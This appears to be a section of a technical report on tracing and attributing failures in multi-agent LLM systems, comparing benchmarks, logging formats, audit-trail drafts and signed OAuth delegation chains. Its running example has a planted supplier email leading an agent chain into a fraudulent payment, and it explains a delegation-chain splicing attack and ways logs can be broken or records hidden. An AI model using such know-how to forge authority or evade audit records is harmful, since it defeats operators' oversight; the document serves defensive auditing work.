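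Part of the remaining error may come from the labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several defensible explanations, and that benchmarks that accept only one answer make language models look worse than they are. This is plausible given how unsure the Who&When experts were. But the labels cannot explain all of the error, because some logs lack the evidence a judge would need.

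### What missing inputs hide

Who&When records what agents wrote but not the full prompts they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that with such a log, developers cannot reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of the failures in Who&When.

To measure the effect, they built TraceElephant, a benchmark with 220 failures from three agent systems. Software placed between the agents and their models captured every request and response, with no change to the agents themselves. Chen and colleagues then hid parts of the record from the same automated judge, an agent that could search the trace:

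| What the judge could read | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata (such as the agents' configuration) | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither metadata nor inputs | 54% | 17% |

They describe the gain from the bottom row to the top as a 76% improvement in step accuracy, but that is relative, and the absolute gain is 13 percentage points. Inputs matter more for finding the step than for finding the agent, probably because an agent's role is already a good clue to what it might have done wrong.

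Even with the full traces, the judge identified the correct step in only 30% of cases. When it could also rerun the system from a suspected step and test a correction, that rose only to 33%. So a full record makes attribution possible in more cases, but someone or something still has to interpret it.

Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team of agents. The judge located 52% of the errors in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Most of this system's decisive errors occurred early, often in the orchestrator's planning, and their effects showed up much later. An investigator who works back from the last agent is therefore most likely to miss early errors, which are the most common kind.

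Chen and colleagues also define the decisive step differently, as the one where failure becomes inevitable. If an agent makes a mistake and a later agent whose job is to catch it misses it, the blame moves to the later agent. Suppose the payment agent in version A had been instructed to verify new bank details. The sub-agent would still be responsible under Zhang and colleagues' definition, but the payment agent would be responsible under Chen and colleagues'. Either answer is defensible, but choosing between them requires a record of what each agent was supposed to check. The payment agent's seven lines don't include even its own instructions.

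### When no log survives

Text from agents often ends up in reports and emails, while the logs are left behind or lost. *Auditable Agents* (Nian and colleagues) reports an experiment on recovering some of the lost information from the text itself. The experiment uses *implicit execution tracing*, which *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes in full.

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word, and picks it from many candidates by probability. In this method, every agent has a secret key that makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less. Which tokens it favours also depends on the few tokens before. An auditor who holds all the keys can calculate how well the token at position j fits agent a's pattern, a score written xⱼ(a). Single tokens prove little, so the auditor averages the scores over a window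 of w tokens:

f(t, a) = (xₜ(a) + xₜ₊₁(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)) / w

The agent with the highest average probably wrote that stretch. A change in the size of its lead suggests that another agent has taken over.

When four to six agents worked in a chain, a star or a tree, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models that attributed the text without any hidden signal got less than 33% right. A statistical method that compared the text with a profile of each agent reached 73% to 77%, so the hidden signal improved accuracy by less than the comparison with language models suggests.

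In a second test, the researchers removed the agents' names from Who&When logs and asked a model to find the agent responsible for each failure. They tried three ways of presenting the log:

| How the judge read the log | Names intact | Names removed | Names recovered by the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 0% | 22.0% |

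The collapse in the middle column is expected, because a judge cannot identify an agent whose name is missing from the log. The main result is in the right-hand column, where the hidden signals restored roughly half of the lost accuracy. They helped less with identifying the exact step. For the all-at-once judge, step accuracy was 9.7% without names and 10.7% with recovered names.

The method requires every agent to use its key when it writes, and heavy rewriting of the text weakens the signal. Nobody in these experiments tried to forge or remove the signal. Both papers come from the same research group, and Nian and colleagues list their reliance on their own tools as a limitation. The method recovers only the order in which agents' passages appear in the final text, which need not match who sent messages to whom. In the invoice case, it could show that the sub-agent wrote the summary but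 not what the sub-agent had received, so versions A and B would still look the same.

### Recording each transfer of state

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes recording this information when it moves. The paper divides what an agent works with into four stores: the prompt, the session history, a memory that lasts between runs, and the outside environment. A *state transfer* moves something between these stores or to another agent. The term is broader than "handoff" because it includes transfers within one agent. Those matter too, because when a harness condenses an agent's history, the agent continues with an altered version of the job.

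They distinguish eight kinds of transfer:

| Transfer | What happens | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Outside content enters the prompt | Source, trust label and hash of each piece |
| Context assembly | The harness loads rules, tool descriptions and memories into the prompt | Hashes of what it loaded, and which rules the software enforces |
| Compaction | The harness shortens a long prompt | Which identifiers and user constraints it kept or dropped |
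| Memory write | The agent saves something for later runs | Source, writer and result of any verification |
| Consolidation | The harness merges saved memories | Sources, authority and replaced entries |
| Action | The agent changes something outside | Tool, arguments, inputs, permission, approval and time |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | What it restored, and which effects have already taken place |
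| Delegation | An agent gives a task to a sub-agent | Task, inputs and permissions passed on, and the result returned |

A transfer can let in unchecked content, as when the fraudster's account number entered the sub-agent's prompt. It can also lose content in rewriting, as when the summary left out the telephone rule. In one test suite that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction kept only 17% of user constraints on average.

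It can also *restore state incompletely*. Suppose the payment agent crashes after sending the money, and the harness restores the state from just before. The manager's approval now appears unused, so the agent may pay again. A less visible version can occur on the server that runs the model, because the server keeps its calculations on text it has already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of runs in which the harness had discarded part of the conversation. In 25 of 63 cases, the calculations left over from the discarded text changed a later decision, even though that text was no longer in the prompt.

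### One handoff written out

All eight transfers use the same record format, which has six groups of fields. The table shows the record for handoff 4 in version A, where the sub-agent passes its summary to the payment agent. The values are invented except for the previous record's hash, which comes from the earlier hash-chain example.

| Group | What it contains | Entry for handoff 4 |
|---|---|---|
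| i | Type of transfer, step, session, previous record's hash, time | Delegation; step 14; session 52; 7c1e; 09:41:06 |
| ii | Who acted, for which principal, with what permission and approval | Sub-agent, copy 2; for the finance manager; may request payments up to $50,000; no approval yet |
| iii | Inputs, with identifiers, hashes and labels | Item 11: telephone rule, from the manager, trusted. Item 12: email and invoice, from outside, untrusted |
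| iv | Outputs, with identifiers, hashes and labels, and pointers to the full text | Item 15: summary, untrusted because it draws on item 12 |
| v | Checks and their results, and obligations still in force | Permission no wider than the sub-agent's own: pass. Summary contains the telephone rule: fail. In force: telephone rule |
| vi | For actions and rollbacks, identifiers of saved states and of the server's cache | Empty here; the record of the bank transfer would fill it |

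An investigator can now work backwards from the bank transfer and tell apart the three histories that looked alike in the payment agent's log. The transfer's record lists item 15 among its inputs. The record of handoff 4 shows that the sub-agent had item 11, the telephone rule, as an input when it produced item 15. The record of handoff 1 shows that item 11 came from the manager. In version B, item 11 would not appear anywhere. In version C, it would appear among the outputs of handoff 2 but not among the inputs of handoff 4, which would point to the harness.

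Group v contains two checks. The first compares two permissions, which ordinary code can do with the same result every time. The second decides whether a summary preserves a rule's meaning in different words, which takes a language model that can make mistakes or be misled by a planted instruction. Shah and Kathrotia specify this second check only for compaction. The table also applies it to delegation, because a summary written for another agent can lose a rule in the same way. Otherwise, the record would still list the rule as in force, but nothing would compare the rule with the summary.

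The format includes an approval's identifier and how many times the agent has used it, which would expose the double payment. It does not include what the approver saw on the screen.

Because a model might misreport what it read or why it acted, the harness writes these records and keeps them in a store that the agent cannot change. Shah and Kathrotia assume that nobody has compromised the harness and that the operator cannot rewrite the store. They also concede that an attacker could steer an agent onto an unlogged channel. Still, such records might have saved METR much of the work of matching posted messages to their readers in the Hugging Face incident, because content hashes could have linked many of them directly.

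### The test on 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia built software that records all eight transfers and tried it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were sound. The other half contained planted faults from six families, with 20 runs each:

- an outside instruction that carried a false claim about its source
- a user constraint that disappeared during compaction
- a merged memory that seemed to have more authority than its sources
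- an approval that the agent reused after a rollback
- a rollback that left old calculations on the server
- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or misused untrusted data

The state-transfer experiment compared the transfer records with two simpler logs. Lifecycle spans follow the OpenTelemetry pattern and record when each model call or tool call ran. The tool-call log contains only the tool calls, much like the payment agent's log.

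| Log | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs wrongly flagged | Exact faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks by ordinary code only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The spans produced 42 false alarms in 120 sound runs because, without a lasting record of approvals, permitted actions looked suspicious. The tool-call log avoided false alarms but missed most faults that began before the tool call. Checks by ordinary code missed ten faulty runs. In all ten, compaction had reworded a constraint and lost its meaning but kept every identifier. The model-based checks reduced the misses to two.

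Shah and Kathrotia then removed groups of fields to see which ones mattered. Without the inputs and outputs (groups iii and iv), the share of faulty steps found fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. The share was 65.0% without permissions, approvals and saved states (ii and vi), and 83.3% without the comparison of text before and after a rewrite (part of v). The links between inputs and outputs, which the payment agent's log lacks, made the biggest difference.

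The records averaged 524 bytes, so the six handoffs of the invoice case would take up about 3 kilobytes. For seven of the eight transfers, writing the record and running the simple checks took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds. The eighth, compaction, took 81.6 microseconds because the software had to compare identifiers before and after. These figures exclude the full texts, which the records only point to, and the extra model calls. Shah and Kathrotia have not measured the overhead of the check for lost constraints, or how many real losses it would catch.

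### Faults and records from the same authors

The obvious weakness of this test is that the same two people designed the record format, planted the faults and wrote the checks. The results suggest that the format, faults and checks fit together closely. Converted into runs, the reductions from removing the three sets of fields were 60, 40 and 18 correct answers, which add up to the 118 correct answers with full records. With 20 runs per family, these reductions look like three families, two families, and one family minus the two runs missed even with full records. Every fault located therefore seems to have depended on one particular set of fields, which is unlikely to be true of real failures.

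Results on other benchmarks are also much better for planted errors than for natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to pick out the faulty step. It found 90.9% of planted errors in Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, but only 27.1% of the natural failures in TraceElephant. TraceElephant also gave the program far fewer examples to learn from, so planting does not account for the whole difference. Deng and colleagues saw a smaller drop, from 80.3% on Who&When Pro to 52.7% on the natural failures of Who&When.

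Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that one reason for this is that planting an error can leave a mark unrelated to the mistake. In one system in Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the planted error. A rule that always chose the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, was right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, scored 58.8%. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a simple classifier that saw one turn at a time found 65.7% of planted errors and 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the natural ones.

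Shah and Kathrotia's method does not learn from wording, so this shortcut probably did not produce their 98.3%. A bigger concern is that all six fault families involve something going wrong as information or authority moves. In the *Demon Slayer* example, the film table reached the second agent intact, and the agent misread it. A transfer record would show the correct table going in and the wrong count coming out, but somebody would still have to compare them. In TraceElephant, about half the failures came from agents that browse the web, edit code or do similar work, and many of their mistakes may be of this kind.

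The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Zero false alarms in 120 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, even if real work resembled the sound runs that Shah and Kathrotia wrote.

The poor results for the two simpler logs are easier to believe because they follow largely from what those logs leave out. A log with no field for an input's source cannot show that the input came from a fraudster, no matter who planted the fault. Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction on natural failures, a rise from 17% to 30% rather than from 17% to 98%. Their benchmark includes runnable copies of all three agent systems, so someone other than Shah and Kathrotia could add transfer records to those systems, collect new natural failures and count how many the records help to locate.

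## What agent frameworks, protocols and draft standards record at a handoff

Shah and Kathrotia's transfer records exist only in their test software. A company investigating a real payment has to work with whatever its tools recorded. Handoff 2 of the invoice case is a good test of those tools. The orchestrator asks the sub-agent to read the supplier's email and passes along the telephone rule intact. A record that includes the rule would distinguish version A, in which the sub-agent drops it, from version B, in which the manager never gave it.

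### OpenTelemetry: a span without the message

OpenTelemetry publishes naming rules, called conventions, so that traces from different products use the same labels. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a call to an agent produces a span named `invoke_agent`. With default settings and invented values, the span for handoff 2 might look like this:

```
trace ID                     5c0e
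span ID                      b2
parent span ID               a1
start, end                   09:40:48, 09:41:06
gen_ai.operation.name        invoke_agent
gen_ai.provider.name         openai
gen_ai.agent.name            mail-reader
gen_ai.conversation.id       conv-52
gen_ai.usage.input_tokens    1840
gen_ai.usage.output_tokens   96
```

A later version of OpenTelemetry's conventions lists 30 attributes for a call to a remote agent. Only two, the operation and the provider, are mandatory in every case. Software must also record the agent's name and version and the conversation ID if it has them. Another 12 attributes are recommended, mostly model settings and token counts. The list has no attribute for the principal, the permission behind the call or a constraint on the task.

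The telephone rule could appear in the input messages, which are one of four opt-in attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises software not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. So by default, versions A and B would produce nearly identical spans. Version A's input count might be 20 tokens higher, but nobody could tell from the count what the extra tokens were.

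A company can turn on content recording and either put the text in the span itself or keep it in a separate store and put a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the separate store for production systems with a lot of data or sensitive data. These references resemble Shah and Kathrotia's pointers to full texts, but OpenTelemetry's page has only a to-do note in place of a common format for them.

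Even then, the stored text may differ from what the agent received. The conventions allow software to truncate messages before recording them, and the code that uploads the text may modify it. This is sensible for privacy, but it makes version C, in which the harness cuts the rule out of the sub-agent's prompt, harder to recognise. If the stored prompt lacks the rule, an investigator has to find out whether the harness removed it before the model saw it or the logging software removed it afterwards.

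Tracing systems also often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample works well for finding out why a website is slow, but if the company keeps one trace in a hundred at random, there is a 99% chance that it has no trace of the $48,000 payment.

The parent ID shows which span was running when a call began, but it doesn't prove delegation. In an April 2026 proposal, *Add gen_ai.agent.invocation.trigger attribute to invoke_agent spans*, the developer Krishnachaitanyakc pointed out that if agent B's span sits inside agent A's, B ran during A's work, but A may not have deliberately delegated anything to it. The proposed attribute would be "agent" for a call that another agent delegated and "direct" for everything else, including both scheduled jobs and people's requests, so it still wouldn't identify the principal. TinyFish makes the broader complaint that the conventions identify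 the software that ran but not who authorised it or under what constraints.

The conventions are also unfinished. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and on 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, existing software should keep producing the older labels unless a user opts in to the new ones, so two agents in one delegation chain may record the same thing under different names.

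### The OpenAI Agents SDK: content on by default

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, records each run as a trace. According to OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, every agent, model call, tool call and handoff becomes a span in that trace. A handoff has its own type of span, which gives the names of the agent that passed control and the agent that took over. For handoff 2, the span would contain little more than "orchestrator" and "mail-reader", with start and end times. A developer chose these names, so two running copies of the mail reader would look the same.

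The useful evidence is in the neighbouring spans, because the SDK stores the inputs and outputs of model and tool calls by default, which OpenTelemetry does not. The orchestrator's last model call would show what it passed, and the sub-agent's first model call would show what it received. Both would contain the telephone rule in version A, and neither would in version B. In version C, where an input filter removed the rule on the way, only the orchestrator's call would contain it. This is the only format here whose default settings can distinguish all three versions.

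A single setting controls whether traces store sensitive content. A developer who worries about personal data can turn it off, and the spans remain but should lose their inputs and outputs. The setting may not have worked fully in every version. A developer who posts as panilya reported that, with it off, traces still showed the instructions, input and output of agents that other agents had called as tools. The JavaScript version also has an option to disable tracing altogether, according to the registry Tessl.

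By default, the SDK sends its spans to OpenAI's dashboard. This puts a copy of the handoff record on another company's servers, which would make it harder for the operator to change the record later. But the operator's own software produced the spans, so the copy can't prove that they were accurate when sent.

### Agent2Agent: the message itself

Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol Google launched in 2025, lets agents from different companies pass work to each other. It specifies the messages they exchange and is not a logging format. If the sub-agent in the invoice case belonged to an outside firm, the orchestrator would send it an A2A message.

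In A2A, each message must have its own ID, a role and at least one part, which holds content such as text or a file. It may also have a task ID, which links it to a specific task, and a context ID, which groups related tasks. The receiving agent can answer directly or create a task. The task has an ID and a status, such as "working", "completed" or "failed", and can include its results, called artifacts, and a history of messages.

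A saved copy of the orchestrator's message would show whether the orchestrator had passed on the telephone rule, because the rule would be in the text. But A2A lets each side decide how long to keep messages, and an agent that returns a task's history need not return all of it. A2A also treats the receiving firm's agent as opaque, so the caller cannot see what prompt the firm's harness built from the message.

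The role field could mislead an investigator. It is "user" for messages from the calling side and "agent" for replies, so the orchestrator's message would be marked "user" although no person wrote it. The credentials that identify the caller travel in the headers of the web request, outside the message. A company that saves the messages but discards the headers will have no evidence of who made the request.

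When the sub-agent passes its summary to the payment agent, it starts a separate exchange with its own task ID. An A2A message can list the IDs of related tasks, but this is optional. The receiving agent also reports its own status, so "completed" on the sub-agent's task would mean only that the sub-agent had marked the job as done, whether or not anyone had telephoned the supplier.

### How steps join across services

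Each of these records covers only one handoff, or one side of it. To connect them, web services usually send the trace ID along with each request. The common method is W3C Trace Context, a web standard that defines a header called `traceparent`. For handoff 2, with the IDs shortened, it would be:

```
traceparent: 00-5c0e-b2-01
```

The four parts are the version of the format, the trace ID, the ID of the calling span and a flag that indicates whether the caller is recording the trace. The sub-agent's software reads the header, gives its own spans the trace ID 5c0e and records b2 as the parent of the first one. If every service does this, the invoice case produces a single tree:

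| Span | Written by | Span ID | Parent ID | Trace ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay invoice 3318 | Orchestrator | a1 | none | 5c0e |
| Call the mail reader | Orchestrator | b2 | a1 | 5c0e |
| Read the email | Sub-agent | c3 | b2 | 5c0e |
| Call the payment agent | Sub-agent | d4 | c3 | 5c0e |
| Transfer order | Payment agent | e5 | d4 | 5c0e |

An investigator can start at e5 and follow the parent IDs back to the manager's request. But if the sub-agent puts its summary in a queue and the queue software does not copy the header, the payment agent finds no trace ID. It creates a new one, say 91fa, and e5 has no parent. No error appears, and the two resulting traces each look complete. The one containing the transfer begins at the payment agent, so the investigator again has only the last agent's log to work from.

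The same break can happen inside a single toolkit. The Python version of the Agents SDK stores the current span in a variable that exists only within the running program, so if the sub-agent runs on another server, a developer has to send the trace ID there. The JavaScript version lets the developer set the trace ID by hand, or give several traces a common group ID.

A company may deliberately break a trace at the edge of its network by replacing the IDs on requests from outside. Anyone can write anything in a `traceparent` header, and replacing the IDs stops strangers from attaching spans to the company's traces. But unless the company logs the old ID next to the new one, this also cuts the delegation chain between the two organisations, where a dispute over responsibility is most likely.

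Breaks of this kind are easy to look for, because every span without a parent should be a known starting point, such as a person's request or a scheduled job. A payment agent's span should almost always have a parent. Once an investigator has found a break, they can link the two sides using another identifier that both happened to store, perhaps the invoice number or a hash of the summary. Timestamps alone are a poor substitute if the agents handle several invoices a minute.

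Shared credentials cause a different problem by making outsiders' records ambiguous. The bank stores the account that placed the order and has no reason to store the company's trace ID. If the payment agent, a refund agent and a payroll agent all logged in to the bank with one service account, the bank's log would show the same customer for all three. In the invoice case, the company can still match the bank's entry to the payment agent because both logs contain the reference number 77120. If the payment agent had crashed before logging that number, the bank's log would not show which of the three agents sent the money. A separate credential for each running agent would remove the ambiguity.

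Even an unbroken trace with separate credentials shows only which steps followed from which, not that the manager allowed them. Signed delegation formats are meant to fill that gap. Unbroken links also don't make up for missing content, as the poor results of the lifecycle spans in Shah and Kathrotia's test showed.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format designed for auditors from the start. Sharif, who works at CyberSecAI, submitted it as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. The IETF has not adopted it as a standard, and its rules say to cite such drafts only as work in progress. Version 00 appeared on 29 March 2026. Version 01 followed on 19 August and expires on 19 February 2027.

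Version 01 has 12 mandatory fields. A record of handoff 2, with invented and shortened values, might be:

```
record_id          c41d
timestamp          2026-03-30T09:40:48Z
agent_id           urn:agent:orchestrator.example
agent_version      2.1.0
session_id         52
action_type        delegation
action_detail      delegate_agent_id: urn:agent:mail-reader.example
                   delegate_trust_level: L2
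                   task_description_hash: 5be0
                   constraints: "New bank details: telephone first"
outcome            success
trust_level        L2
parent_record_id   c41c
prev_hash          88d2
record_phase       pre_execution
```

The record names both agents. The trust levels run from L0, for an agent with no cryptographic identity, to L4, where both parties have verified each other and somebody monitors them continuously. In a record written before the action, "success" means only that the system authorised the delegation, so it would appear even if the sub-agent never finished.

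The list of constraints, which could contain the telephone rule in plain words, is optional. The draft requires only a hash of the task description, and it forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log to protect privacy. If the company has kept the orchestrator's message elsewhere, the hash can confirm that nobody has changed it. If not, the investigator would have to guess the exact wording to match the hash. Sharif requires companies that keep the raw text to store it in a separate, access-controlled system.

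Hashing protects personal data less than the draft suggests. The draft states that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original, which is true for a long, unpredictable text. But an ordinary computer can hash all 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers in minutes and find which one matches a given hash.

The records form a hash chain, and signatures are optional. The draft also suggests storing a hash of each session in a separate system, to guard against someone who recomputes the whole chain. According to Sharif, hashing and signing take about 2 milliseconds a record, and an outside timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds.

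#### What version 01 changed

Sharif's first version did not specify when software had to write a record. Developers who implemented it noticed that a log could follow every rule and still give no evidence that a check had stopped anything, because the software might have written the entry afterwards. Version 01 therefore adds the twelfth field, `record_phase`, which states whether the record dates from before, during or after the action. Software must now record a refusal before the action would have run. In systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it must also record every delegation and payment beforehand, then write a second record with the result.

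The new version also covers who writes the log. At L0 and L1, an agent may record its own actions but should declare that it does. From L2 upwards, a separate component, such as a gateway that carries all the agent's traffic, should write the records and sign them with its own key, though this is not required. The new version also adds standard reasons for refusals, single-use numbers that expose a replayed record, timestamps from outside authorities, and a fingerprint of the full content that can be kept after the content is deleted.

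In the revision, the instructions for checking a log still have the verifier test each signature with the agent's public key. A verifier who followed them literally would reject every record that an independent gateway had signed.

The treatment of deleted records also weakens the chain. If someone has a legal right to have their data erased, the operator replaces the record with a marker (a tombstone) containing the original record's hash, and the checking software accepts the resulting break. This is a reasonable compromise between erasure and auditing, but an operator could also use it to hide what the orchestrator had passed on and give privacy as the reason. The auditor would see that a record was missing but could not recover it unless a copy existed elsewhere.

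The largest gap in recording delegation chains is the link between one agent's records and another's. In OpenTelemetry, a span's parent is the step that called it, but in the Agent Audit Trail, `parent_record_id` refers only to the previous record in the same session. Each agent keeps its own trail, and the first record of every session must have an empty parent and an empty previous hash, so a sub-agent's trail has no mandatory field that leads back to the orchestrator. The draft requires the delegation record to refer to the new session when an agent splits into parallel paths, but its list of delegation fields has no place for that reference. An investigator could therefore have to match two agents' trails by agent ID and time, even if both hash chains are intact.

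An easy fix would be to put the sub-agent's session ID in the orchestrator's record, and the ID and hash of that record in the sub-agent's first record. Altering the orchestrator's record would then break a link in the sub-agent's log too.

### Context packages

The formats above describe a handoff after a developer has decided what to pass. Amazon Web Services' guide *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* covers that decision. It treats a handoff as a data contract, so the sender knows what to include and the receiver knows what to expect. Without that contract, the receiver has to ask again or guess.

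AWS recommends a structured "context package" containing the task description, the work already completed, the relevant material from memory and the reason for the handoff. The format should have a version number so that a receiver can reject a malformed package. AWS also advises companies to track how completely context transfers, and to treat escalation to a person as separate from routing between agents. An agent that lacks a skill should pass the job to another agent. It should escalate to a person when confidence is low, the stakes are high or too many attempts have failed.

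For handoff 2, a package might describe the task as "read the supplier's email", list no completed work, attach the supplier's file and name mailbox access as the reason for the handoff. The telephone rule would have to go in the task description, since AWS lists no separate field for constraints. When the sub-agent later left the rule out of its package to the payment agent, that package could still contain all four parts, and the payment agent would accept it. If packages had a mandatory field for obligations, like the one in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, software could compare the two packages and catch the omission before the payment agent started work.

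AWS's advice is mainly about preventing stalled work, and much of it concerns agents that wait for each other forever. But a company that logged each package as sent and as received would have much of what an investigator needs to answer the second and third questions below.

### The formats against the investigator's questions

| | OpenTelemetry | OpenAI Agents SDK | A2A | Agent Audit Trail | AWS package |
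|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who passed the work, and to whom? | Receiver's name if available; caller through the parent span | Names of both agents | Message ID; sender's credentials are outside the message | IDs of both agents | No field listed |
| What did the sender pass? | Opt-in | Stored by default | Full content | Hash; constraints optional | Task, completed work, memory, reason |
| What did the receiver get? | Opt-in, possibly shortened | Stored by default | Message as delivered, but not the model's prompt | Optional hash | Only if the receiver logs it |
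| Under what authority? | No field | No field | No field in the message | Trust level and whether the system allowed it; no principal | No field listed |
| What came back? | Opt-in | Stored by default | Status, with any results | Outcome; optional hash | No field listed |
| Is the record trustworthy? | No built-in protection | No built-in protection; copy at OpenAI by default | No built-in protection for saved messages | Hash chain; optional signatures | No protection specified |

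## Signed delegation chains: proving who authorised each step

None of the formats in that table has a field for the principal behind a handoff, so investigators often have to look for the principal in an *access token*, a short-lived credential that a program presents when it asks another system to do something. An authorisation server issues these tokens under OAuth, a widely used web standard. If the payment agent presents a signed token with its transfer order, the bank can check that the right server issued the token, that it has not expired and that it permits transfers.

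The token may not show that an agent was involved at all. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), the standard for swapping one token for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the payment agent's token names only the finance manager, and the bank cannot tell the two apart. Under delegation, the token names the manager as its subject and the agent as its "actor". An actor entry can contain an earlier one, so after several exchanges the token might include:

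```
sub      finance-manager
scope    payments:create
act      payment-agent
  act    mail-reader
    act  orchestrator
```

The outermost `act` identifies the agent now acting, and the innermost identifies the one that acted first. Together they resemble a delegation chain, but only the server signs them. Any edit would invalidate the server's signature, but the token contains no evidence from the agents themselves that the handoffs took place. Jones tells recipients to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, and calls them "informational only".

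### A valid token with a false history

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up from February 2026, explains how an attacker could get an honest server to sign a delegation chain that never existed. Suppose the company's payroll has a separate chain, from an HR manager through a payroll orchestrator to a payroll agent. An attacker who controls the invoice orchestrator already has the finance manager's token, and copies the payroll agent's credential from a shared log. The attacker then submits the finance manager's token to the authorisation server as the subject and the payroll agent's credential as the actor.

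Both tokens are genuine, and the standard doesn't require the server to check that they belong to the same job. The server issues a correctly signed token in which the payroll agent acts for the finance manager, with the orchestrator as the earlier actor, even though the payroll agent was never given that job.

The standard already warns against relying on earlier actors, but the write-up argues that auditors will use a history of those actors if a system logs it. That concern is fair here, because an investigator who trusted the token would blame the payroll agent. A token can list who may act on it next, which makes the attack harder, but this restricts only the actor's identity, not where its credential came from. The write-up argues from the text of the standard and reports no test on a running server, so it doesn't show how many real servers would accept the splice.

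Two drafts from 2026 add a signature for each step. In *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026), the server that adds an actor also signs a separate receipt for that step, which includes a hash of the previous receipt. This helps when a job crosses several companies' servers, because a later server cannot rewrite an earlier server's receipt. It would not stop the splice, because the honest server that adds the false step would also sign a receipt for it.

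Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish "declared" chains, which depend on trusting the server, from "verified" chains, in which each actor signs its own step. With a verified chain, a copied credential should not be enough for the splice, because the attacker would also need the payroll agent's private key. An agent joins the chain only when it acts towards someone else, so the bank, which only receives the order, would not appear. A receiver can optionally sign an acknowledgement that it accepted responsibility for a request.

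### Human Delegation Provenance

The token above contains a permission to create payments but not what the manager asked for. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, proposes a token that includes the request and travels with the job. The protocol, Human Delegation Provenance, works like this:

1. The *issuer*, for example the company's own software, agrees a session ID with the software that runs the agents.
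2. The issuer writes a token with the person's identifier, the session ID, an expiry time and the scope of the authorisation. The scope includes the request in ordinary language and can limit the tools and the number of handoffs. The issuer signs all this on the person's behalf.
3. Each agent that takes part adds a *hop*, a numbered entry with its name, the time, a summary of what it intends to do and the number of the hop that led to it.
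4. Each hop gets a signature that also covers everything before it:

σₙ = Sign(σ₀, hop₁, …, hopₙ₋₁, hopₙ)

Here σ₀ is the issuer's signature on the authorisation. The earlier hops include their own signatures, and hopₙ is the new entry before signing. As in a hash chain, a change to hop 1 also invalidates the signature on every later hop.

In version A of the invoice case, where the sub-agent drops the telephone rule, the main contents of the token might be:

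```
principal   finance-manager
intent      Pay invoice 3318. If the bank details have changed,
            telephone the supplier first.
max_hops    3
hop 1       orchestrator    Ask mail reader for invoice details   (after 0)
hop 2       mail-reader     Pass details to payment agent         (after 1)
hop 3       payment-agent   Order transfer of $48,000             (after 2)
```

The manager's words reach the payment agent even though the sub-agent's summary leaves the rule out. In version B, where the manager never gave the rule, the intent would be only "Pay invoice 3318". A copy of the token kept by the last agent would show the difference between these two histories, which its ordinary log could not. The copy would not distinguish version A from version C, in which the harness cut the rule from the sub-agent's prompt, because a hop contains a short description and not the message. The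 protocol also relies on other software to compare actions with the intent, so the payment agent could have the rule and still break it.

A verifier checks seven things in order: the protocol version, the expiry time, the issuer's signature, the numbering of the hops, the signature on each hop, the limit on hops, and the session ID. It needs only the issuer's public key, the session ID and the current time, so it can work offline. Dalugoda puts the time for checking ten hops at under 2 milliseconds.

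Helixar's *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (2026), the version that Dalugoda's company submitted to the IETF, contains a mistake in its instructions for checking the issuer's signature. The issuer signs the token while its list of hops is empty, but the instructions leave the filled-in list in the data being checked. A verifier who followed them literally would reject every token to which an agent had added a hop.

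The checks catch a forged authorisation, an altered hop and a token reused in another session. An action with no token is also easy to spot. Dalugoda's threat model excludes attackers who steal the issuer's key or interfere with session set-up. The protocol also cannot detect when a planted instruction gets a legitimate agent to record a genuine hop with a misleading summary. Dalugoda says the checks detect the removal of a hop, but they do so only if a later hop exists. Anyone can remove hop 3 from the end of a chain, and hops 1 and 2 will still pass.

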